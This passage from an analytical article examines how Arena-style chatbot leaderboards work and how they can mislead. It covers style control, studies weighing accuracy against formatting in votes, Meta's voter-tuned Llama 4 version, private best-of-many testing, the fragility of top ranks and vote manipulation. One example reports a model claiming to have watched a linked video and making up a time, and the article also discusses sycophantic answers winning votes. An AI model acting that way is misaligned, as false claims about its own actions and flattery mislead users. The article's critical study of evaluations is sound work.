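The two "mini" models fell the furthest. This makes sense if a small model can learn a large model's layout more easily than its knowledge, but LMSYS didn't check whether the answers were correct.

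Style control later became the default view of the main text ranking. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for its web-search ranking in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

### When style is part of the value

A style-controlled score estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long and heavily formatted as its rival's. But clear headings help readers find things faster, and a longer answer may include a step that a shorter one leaves out. LMSYS acknowledged that length may correlate with real quality, for example when an answer to a reasoning problem explains each step.

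Suppose two models each add 200 tokens to an answer about a medicine. One warns about dangerous combinations, and the other repeats the question and wishes the user well. Style control deducts the same amount from both because it only counts tokens. The model that added the warning keeps some credit if its answers win more often than their length predicts, but it still loses whatever an average answer gains from 200 extra tokens.

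Other controls raise the same issue. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds controls for the number of emoji and for five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, though LMArena concedes that a positive tone may go with better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival ranking, also adjusts for loading time, even though a faster answer saves the user time.

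One of Arena's later corrections is easier to defend. In 2026, the company began turning 10 percent of ordinary chats into battles partway through. It found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers, and it added a term to remove that advantage. The advantage depends on which model the user happened to be talking to, so it is weak evidence of the new answer's quality.

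Which ranking is more useful depends on what someone needs. A person choosing a chatbot to read every day should probably want style to count, but a company that feeds a model's answers into another program has no use for attractive headings.

### Are close contests decided by formatting?

Liu (2026) used 11 features of the text, such as word count and bold type, to predict the winners of about 98,000 Arena battles. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.656. When the two models' overall win rates were within 5 percentage points, predictions based on these features scored 0.585, while predictions based on which models were competing scored 0.53. Liu concluded that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models, and that the top of the leaderboard had become "a beauty pageant".

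This conclusion goes too far. Liu selected close battles by choosing models with similar win rates, so knowing the models' names was bound to help little in predicting the winner. Two equally strong models can still give answers of very different quality to the same request, and the better answer may also be the longer one. The effect of word count was also 76 percent smaller in close battles.

Liu also found that a measure of flattery didn't predict wins. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, people rated sycophantic answers more highly. But those participants were discussing their own quarrels, whereas most Arena requests are for information, writing or practical help, which give a model less opportunity to take the user's side. The automatic score Liu used may also miss subtle flattery.

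### Scoring the accuracy of every answer

Separating accuracy from style requires measuring both for each answer. Fradkin and colleagues did this for 128,317 English-language battles between 105 models, from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. They had a language model, GLM 5.2, score every answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy and told it to ignore style, length, tone and helpfulness. They then fitted a random-coefficients model in which a person's utility from an answer depends on its judged accuracy, 13 features of its style and the language model that wrote it, and let these effects vary by request and by person.

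The researchers assumed that a lower accuracy score never makes an answer more attractive, and they estimated from the votes how much each point matters. The table uses those estimates to show how likely a voter with average tastes is to prefer an answer with a perfect accuracy score over a lower-scoring one from the same model in the same style.

| Accuracy score of the other answer | Chance that the perfect answer wins |
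|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 1 | 95% |

Accuracy had the largest effect of any factor measured, but mainly at the low end of the scale. An answer scored 7 for accuracy wins 73 percent of the time against one scored 3, while a perfect answer wins only 57 percent of the time against one scored 7. The accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60 percent of the time, so near the top of the accuracy scale, a typical difference in length matters slightly more than a typical difference in accuracy.

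However, a standard deviation of length is a big difference. A tenth of the answers had 81 tokens or fewer and a tenth had 1,700 or more, which suggests that one standard deviation means roughly tripling the length. Some of the benefit of length must also come from content. GLM scored only whether an answer was correct, so a full answer and a partial one could both get 10. As Caoui points out, an estimated preference for length probably includes a preference for completeness.

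Two of the scored answers illustrate the scale. One user asked when China holds its college entrance examination. The answer correctly gave 7 and 8 June for 2023 and 2024, but also said that the exam is usually on the last weekend of June. GLM scored it 5. Another user linked to a video of a ball game and asked when a certain player came up to bat. The model claimed to have watched the video and made up a time. GLM scored this answer 0. The estimates imply that voters would choose an answer like the first over a perfect one 38 percent of the time, and would almost never choose an answer like the second.

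About half of the voting advantage of models with high benchmark scores (results on standard tests) seems to come from answers that are more accurate or better presented. In the study's simpler analysis, which ignored style and accuracy, ten extra points on a benchmark index were associated with a 56 percent chance of winning. Including style and judged accuracy reduced this to 53 percent. The researchers added both at once, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

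### Do 16 percent of users ignore accuracy?

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16 percent of users put no weight on judged accuracy. This figure depends heavily on how they modelled differences between people. They assumed the weights follow a normal curve and set negative weights to zero. When they allowed negative weights, the model fitted the votes about equally well and implied that 10 percent of users mildly prefer answers judged less accurate.

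A version with three types of user fitted better than either. It estimated that 35 percent of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48 percent give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17 percent give it 5.3 times the average. The last group therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the total weight on accuracy. The votes are good evidence that some people respond to accuracy much more than others, but not that exactly 16 percent ignore it.

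Errors by the AI judge, GLM, complicate this further. A well-informed user who votes for a correct answer will look indifferent to accuracy if GLM has wrongly marked that answer down. To check GLM, the researchers had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, score the answers in 1,400 battles. The two models agreed 81 percent of the time on whether an answer's accuracy was low, medium or high, but Claude agreed with only 46 percent of GLM's medium scores, compared with 91 percent of its high ones. Random errors in the scores would make votes look less sensitive to accuracy than they are, particularly in the middle of the scale.

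The two judges might also share a bias. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences between answers didn't correlate with concrete measures of alignment. Fradkin and colleagues gave their judge a narrower task, and disagreements between the two models weren't significantly related to length, tables or emoji. This is reassuring, but comparing the models wouldn't reveal a bias toward confident prose that both shared.

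The estimate also treats every battle as if it came from a different person. Someone may care a lot about accuracy when she asks about her taxes and very little when she asks for a limerick, and the data would show her as two people with different tastes. So "16 percent of users" might be closer to 16 percent of votes.

### Can voters see the errors?

Even a perfect judge wouldn't show whether voters care about an error they overlook. Suppose a voter always rejects an answer if she notices a mistake in it, and otherwise picks at random. If she notices 14 percent of small mistakes, she will choose a perfect answer over one with a small mistake 57 percent of the time (14 percent plus half of the remaining 86). Voters who notice every mistake would produce the same result if only 14 percent of them cared. An estimated weight on accuracy therefore combines how much people value accuracy with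 how well they detect errors.

A plausible explanation for the pattern of the estimates is that voters often miss factual errors. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer. They can tell when an answer misses the point or when a program won't run, but they can't tell a wrong date from a right one.

Some experiments support this. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers containing deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to spot than bad grammar because finding them takes knowledge or checking. The graduate students in the study by Chiang and colleagues also seem to have caught errors that Arena voters missed, but the students had more time and a search engine, so the comparison doesn't show the effect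 of expertise alone.

Arena's Expert ranking doesn't fill this gap, because it selects requests without testing voters' knowledge. Launched in November 2025, it uses the 5.5 percent of requests that show the most specific and demanding reasoning, and Arena reports that it separates models more sharply. The people who write these requests may often be experts, but Arena doesn't check. A direct test would show a random half of voters a list of each answer's factual errors before they vote. If error-free answers won much more often among those voters, that would suggest most voters care about accuracy but need help judging it.

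### Serving people what they like

Users also disagree about style, which average effects don't show. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical one 54 percent of the time, yet 42 percent of users prefer the answer without it. 46 percent dislike emoji, and 9 percent prefer shorter answers. Arena's style control uses one coefficient per feature for everyone, so it can adjust only for the average taste.

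These differences explain why choosing among ten models' answers for each simulated user had a predicted win rate of 65 percent against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model on average. The chosen models averaged 63 on the benchmark index, compared with 70 for Gemini, so people may prefer answers from models that do worse on tests. Those answers weren't necessarily less accurate, because the procedure considered each answer's judged accuracy when choosing. Part of the gain came from having ten answers to choose from, since picking the best of ten answers from Gemini alone won 61 percent of the time.

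A further test, in which the researchers told Gemini each simulated user's tastes, such as "Do not use any emojis", gives clearer evidence about presentation. The resulting answers had a predicted win rate of 68 percent. Almost all of the improvement came from links, emoji, tables and length, and very little from accuracy. Links alone accounted for 42 percent of the gain. The preference model values a link the same whether or not it works, and the researchers warn that some of the added links may not work. If links were worth nothing to users, the predicted win rate would be 61 percent. No people voted on these answers, so these figures depend on the estimated tastes being right and staying the same across requests.

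### From votes to consumer surplus

Caoui used the same two periods of Arena votes to estimate how much better off language models made people between July 2024 and July 2025. Caoui measured each model's "intelligence" by its benchmark scores, its ability to reason before answering and how much text it can handle at once, but didn't check whether individual answers were correct.

Voters generally favoured models with higher benchmark scores, but this depended on the benchmark and the request. Higher scores on knowledge tests helped with every kind of request. Higher scores on coding tests helped with code and mathematics, but were associated with less appealing answers for at least half of writing, conversation and information requests. A developer could therefore improve a model's coding and still lose votes on other kinds of requests.

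Caoui used the votes to estimate the utility that a person could expect from each model on a given request, then put these estimates into the logit formula for consumer surplus. The result is in units of utility because Arena has no prices. Caoui then averaged the results over simulated users and over a mix of topics that matched the use of ChatGPT. Caoui did the calculation twice, once assuming that people pick the best model for each request and once assuming that they use one company's models for everything. To separate intelligence from style, Caoui also calculated what the 2025 models would be worth if they all wrote in the average style of 2024.

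| | July 2024 | July 2025, with 2024 style | July 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for each request | 4.60 | 5.66 | 6.35 | 38% |
| One company for everything | 3.38 | 4.43 | 5.21 | 54% |

In the first row, 1.06 of the 1.75-unit increase remains when style is held at its 2024 level, so Caoui attributes 61 percent of the gain to intelligence. That share is 71 percent for coding and 56 percent for practical guidance.

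The 61 percent could be too low, because Caoui counts length as style. The average answer grew from 563 tokens to 995 between the two periods, and some of the additional text was presumably useful. But it could be too high, because the 2025 calculation includes 22 models and the 2024 one includes 11. In the logit formula, even an exact copy of a model adds value, so duplicating every model would raise the total by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 units. That is about 40 percent of the increase in the first row, and Caoui's method attributes the effect of new models to intelligence. Real new models offer some variety, so the true correction would be smaller.

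The 38 percent increase also depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point, which Caoui sets at the average utility of a vote that both answers are bad. Setting that utility to one instead would reduce the increase to 31 percent.

The dollar figures also depend on the zero point, and on the date of the \$98 survey value. Caoui gets the lower figure, a gain of \$37 a month, by treating the \$98 as the value in July 2024, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues date the survey to July 2025. If the \$98 is the value in July 2025, the gain falls to \$27 a month. The votes are reasonable evidence that people found the 2025 models' answers more appealing, but they give only a rough idea of how much that was worth.

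Developers have since released better models than any in either study. Even in this older sample, 65 percent of answers scored at least 8 for accuracy. If newer models make fewer serious mistakes, more battles will pair two answers near the top of the scale, where accuracy had little effect on votes. Presentation would then decide more battles, and developers would have more reason to tune a model's style for voters, as Meta did with a special version of Llama 4 in 2025. But people may also ask better models harder questions, which would lead to new errors that voters may or may not notice.

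## How robust is an arena ranking to selective testing, gaming and noise?

When Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", according to the launch announcement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. That version ranked second, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. People could only download a different version, which came 32nd when LMArena tested it, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

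In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 battles for people to inspect and promised to update its policies. The released Maverick wasn't a bad model by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models in Epoch's benchmark index at the time. The arena's list and Epoch's contain different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable, but the experimental version's score was clearly a poor guide to the model people could use.

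### Publishing the best of several scores

Meta had also tested many versions privately before the launch. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the code-named models who had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, plus 16 more from Meta in the ranking for questions about images. Developers could see the private scores and choose which version to release.

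These counts are approximate because a model may misidentify its maker. The period also happened to include the run-up to Llama 4, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops competing models. But LMArena disputes how much developers gained from testing many versions, not whether they did so.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. Suppose a company submits $N$ copies of a model whose true score is $\theta$. Each copy's measured score differs from $\theta$ by a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score will on average be

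$$E[\text{highest score}] = \theta + \sigma\, e_N,$$

where $e_N$ is the average value of the highest of $N$ draws from a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws and 2.25 for fifty. The table assumes that the copies face evenly matched opponents with known scores, and that no battles are tied.

| Identical copies tested | Inflation with 1,000 votes per copy | Inflation with 3,000 votes per copy |
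|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports a similar simulation based on real Arena data, in which 50 tests with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points. The table's figure of 14 would drop to about 12 if a third of the battles were ties, so LMArena's estimate seems reasonable for identical models. LMArena adds that the inflation fades as new people vote. If LMArena pools old and new votes, the 11 points will shrink to about 7 after 2,000 more votes and to about 1 after 27,000.

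Singh and colleagues' own simulation gave much larger effects, though their paper is inconsistent about the size. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The result depends on how much the scores vary. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than random error alone would produce with 3,000 votes. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, LMArena objects that the simulation mixes random error with real differences between versions.

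Singh and colleagues also ran two tests on Arena itself. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that this was ordinary statistical noise, which is correct, since the margins of error were about 20 points each. But a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained a few places. In the second test, two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. This gap probably reflects, in part, a real difference between the versions, but one pair can't show how much versions usually differ.

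If the tested versions really differ, only part of the winner's lead is inflation. Suppose a company tests 27 versions with 3,000 votes each, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The winner will score about 33 points above the average version. About 28 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that version, and the other 5 will fade as new votes arrive. LMArena considers the real part a benefit. According to The Decoder, it said that helping developers suit the preferences of millions of people was positive.

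This is a good defence if voters prefer the version that is also most useful, but Maverick shows that a company can win votes with a version it doesn't release. A rival that could test only one version would also be at a disadvantage of about 28 points, nearly twice the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. Collecting more votes wouldn't remove that disadvantage. Whether private testing distorts the ranking therefore depends mostly on whether every developer has the same opportunity to test.

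### Battle data and retired models

Singh and colleagues argued that developers had unequal opportunities to test models and to learn from Arena's data. LMArena disputed much of this.

| Charge by Singh and colleagues | Reply by LMArena |
|---|---|
| Only a few favoured developers knew they could test many versions | The policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed |
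| Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all battle data, while fully open-source models received 8.9 percent | Open models took part in 40.9 percent, once open-weight models such as Llama are included |
| One Google or OpenAI model could appear in 34 percent of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3 percent for a model from Reka, a small start-up | The best models appear more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience |
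| 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, but Arena listed only 47 as retired | It would mark retired models clearly |
| Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate | The experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, not Arena's voters |

The disagreement about open models' share of the data is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, and report 29.7 percent for the first group and 8.9 percent for the second. Together these make 38.6 percent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

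It is harder to say who knew about private testing. A small laboratory could read the published policy on unreleased models without learning that it may submit 27 versions at once, and Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena points out that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI, though some of the Cohere models were part of the researchers' own experiment.

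Appearing in more battles gives a model's developer more data, though it doesn't have to bias the model's score, because Arena reweights the votes. A developer that runs its own model receives every request Arena sends to the model, whereas one whose model is hosted by another company could ask for only 20 percent of the data from its battles. Past requests help predict future ones. In data Cohere received from Arena, 7.3 percent of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

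To see how useful such data could be, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of Arena data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena, and GPT-4o chose the better answer to each request. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions.

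| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The improvement on ArenaHard is large, and Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had learned to suit Arena without getting better in general. They may be right, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it wouldn't show whether the model had become better at writing answers for real people. Comparing the three copies on requests from another chatbot's users would be more informative. LMArena is right that the experiment doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself, although Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena's ranking.

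The charge about retired models is that Arena removed open models more often than proprietary ones, and that removal can make scores unreliable when the mix of requests changes. The difference in removal rates was small. Arena had stopped showing 80 percent of proprietary models, 88 percent of open-weight models and 89 percent of fully open-source ones. The mix of requests did change, with Russian requests rising from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. If a model was unusually good at Russian but was retired in 2023, its score would understate how well it would do later.

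Singh and colleagues simulated a ranking of four models on two kinds of task. Retiring one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, altered the final ranking. They had given the models very different strengths on the two tasks, so the simulation shows that the effect can occur but not how large it is on Arena.

### What Arena changed

Arena has since adopted some of the proposed reforms. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that announces a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it. This rule addresses what Meta did with Maverick. Under the policy, Arena also lists all retired models publicly.

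LMArena had promised to mark a new model's score as provisional only if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Arena now marks the score of any model that its developer tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena can also discard old votes. According to its changelog, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards. If a score uses only votes cast after the developer chose which version to release, that choice can't have inflated it.

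The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. These instructions could make a model more appealing to Arena's voters than it is elsewhere. The later version no longer mentions this option.

Arena rejected the reform that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent, which was to publish the score of every version tested. Developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any version. Arena also sets no fixed limit on how many versions they can test, whereas Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of three at a time. Readers of the ranking therefore can't tell whether a company tested one version or picked the best of thirty.

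### Two votes out of 57,477

Even if every developer submitted only one model, the order at the top could depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied an older set of 57,477 Arena votes in which one version of GPT-4 ranked just ahead of another. Removing two votes, or 0.003 percent of the total, reversed their order. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

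Huang and colleagues use the slope of the fitted model to estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models' scores, because trying every possible pair of votes would take far too long. They then remove the votes with the largest estimated effects and recalculate the scores from scratch. This means every reversal they report is real, though the method can miss some.

The most influential votes are upsets. Suppose a model was expected to win a battle with probability $p$ but lost. Removing that battle takes away $p$ predicted wins and no actual ones, so the model's score has to rise until the two totals match again. If its opponents' scores stay the same, it rises by about

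$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{p}{\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)},$$

where the sum covers all of the model's battles. Consider a model with 5,000 battles in which $p_m(1-p_m)$ averages 0.2. Removing one loss that it had a 95 percent chance of winning raises its score by about 0.17 points on Arena's scale. Removing a loss in an even battle raises it by only half as much.

Both votes that Huang and colleagues removed were upsets of this kind. The second-placed GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. On the figures above, removing two such losses would overcome a lead of only a third of a point, at which voters would prefer the leading model 50.05 percent of the time. The reversal shows that the two models were practically tied. The votes needn't have been fraudulent or mistaken, since a weak model sometimes gives a better answer.

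This fragility is different from sampling error, which is how much a score would vary if Arena collected a new random set of votes. In the example, the score's margin of error is about 11 points, so a lead of a third of a point was already too small to mean anything. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the order, but Huang and colleagues examine the worst case, in which someone removes exactly the votes that favour one side.

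The margin of error and the removal test also respond differently to more data. In the example, removing about 90 upset losses, or nearly 2 percent of the model's battles, would reverse a 15-point lead. With ten times as many battles, the margin of error would fall to about 3.5 points and the lead would be clearly real, but removing the same 2 percent could still reverse it. The test therefore helps judge what would happen if a small group of voters were unusual, dishonest or missing. Huang and colleagues found that even in rankings based on margins of error, removing a small share of votes could make a model lose its place as the only leader.

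They applied the same test to other rankings and to sports.

| Source of comparisons | Removals that change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| American professional basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena for questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena for web design | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena for web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
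| Men's professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, judged by people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In MT-bench, experts compared models' answers to 80 questions designed to reveal differences in skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and the choice of questions made its ranking more robust. This makes sense, because careful experts are less likely to cast surprising votes and hard questions separate good models from bad ones. But MT-bench also covered only six models, so its top two were less likely to be nearly tied than the top two in a much longer ranking. Having experts judge closely matched models on both MT-bench and arena questions would show how much the experts and the questions contribute.

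### Ranks as ranges

Alongside each model's score-based rank, Arena now shows a "rank spread", the range of positions consistent with the margins of error. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose score ranges lie entirely above this model's, which is the rank Chiang and colleagues used. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose score ranges reach above the bottom of this model's. If three models score 1500, 1496 and 1488, each with a margin of 5 points, their spreads are 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3.

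Checking whether two models' uncertainty ranges overlap can miss real differences between them. If two independent scores each have a margin of error of 5 points, the margin for the gap between them is about 7, not 10. A gap of 8 points would then be statistically significant even though the ranges overlap. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) therefore calculates the uncertainty of the gap between each pair of models. A model's rank is uncertain to the extent that its gaps with other models could be either positive or negative.

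They also let each model's score depend on the request. Arena tags requests with categories such as code, mathematics and creative writing, and they gave each model a general score plus an adjustment for each tag. They fitted this to about 140,000 Arena votes and reported results for ten models. The table shows some of the estimated ranks for single-tag requests, with 95 percent ranges in brackets.

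| Model | Code | Specific requests | Real-world requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–9) | 1 (1–4) |
| Grok 4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–1) | 9 (4–10) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 5 (2–9) | 5 (2–10) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 8 (2–10) | 7 (4–10) |

Qwen-Max ranks first for code and last for specific requests, and its two ranges don't overlap. Most of the other differences in the table are less certain. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 could rank anywhere from first to eighth for code, so the higher scores of three other models aren't enough reason for a company to reject it for coding.

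Even these ranges may be too narrow. The researchers treated each turn of a conversation as an independent comparison, although the same person judged every turn in it. They calculated 100 ranges, so about five would probably miss the true rank even if every assumption held. Real requests usually have several tags, so an estimate for requests tagged only "specific" assumes that the effects of tags add up.

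### False and careless votes

Close scores also make a ranking easier to manipulate. A 2025 study by Rui Min and others, described by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred false votes among about 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Arena's ranking. Another 2025 study, by Yangsibo Huang and others, showed that voters could often tell which model had written an answer even with the names hidden, and so could consistently vote for or against that model. Several of Arena's creators co-wrote this second study.

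Arena already used bot detection, limits on votes from one internet address and checks for suspicious voters, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Yangsibo Huang and others proposed further defences, including requiring voters to log in, limiting how often they can vote and improving the detection of malicious votes. Each makes vote rigging harder, but a login requirement may also put off honest visitors and change who votes. Singh and colleagues also point out that Arena tells developers the code names of their unreleased models. A developer's staff could then recognize their own model if its code name appears.

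None of this shows that anyone has manipulated the real ranking. Singh and colleagues couldn't investigate this because Arena removes suspicious votes from the data it publishes, and outsiders can't see how many suspicious votes Arena fails to catch.

Careless voting can change ranks. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10 percent of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Arena has also found carelessness that is systematic. In May 2026 it reported that people whose ordinary chats it had turned into battles tended to favour the answer on the left. It added a correction, which is easy to do because it knows which answer was on which side. Random votes are harder to correct for because Arena doesn't know who cast them.

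### When the ranked companies are customers

Arena has sold an evaluation service since September 2025, and its customers include the developers it ranks, according to IT之家. Its annualized revenue grew from \$30 million in January 2026 to \$100 million in June. It raised \$150 million in January (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*) and another \$200 million in October, at a valuation of \$3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

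The market research firm Sacra says that Arena's customers pay according to how much testing they do. Arena therefore earns more when developers evaluate more versions of their models. If the same rules applied to paid evaluations, limiting private tests to three versions at a time or publishing every score could reduce this income. Developers might buy fewer evaluations if they thought a poor result would become public.

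When Arena announced its October funding, it said that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it had begun to fill this role. There is no direct evidence that a customer has bought a better rank, and such a purchase would be hard to hide completely. Voters don't see the models' names, and Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes. The greater risk comes from decisions that affect all developers but benefit some more than others, such as how many versions a company may test, which results it may withhold and how often its models appear.

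Outsiders can't fully check those decisions because Arena publishes only a fraction of its data. Singh and colleagues had to discover private models by collecting battles from the site and questioning the models. For each ranked model, Arena could publish how many versions the developer had tested and whether the developer was a paying customer. This would make such checks much easier without revealing any private scores.
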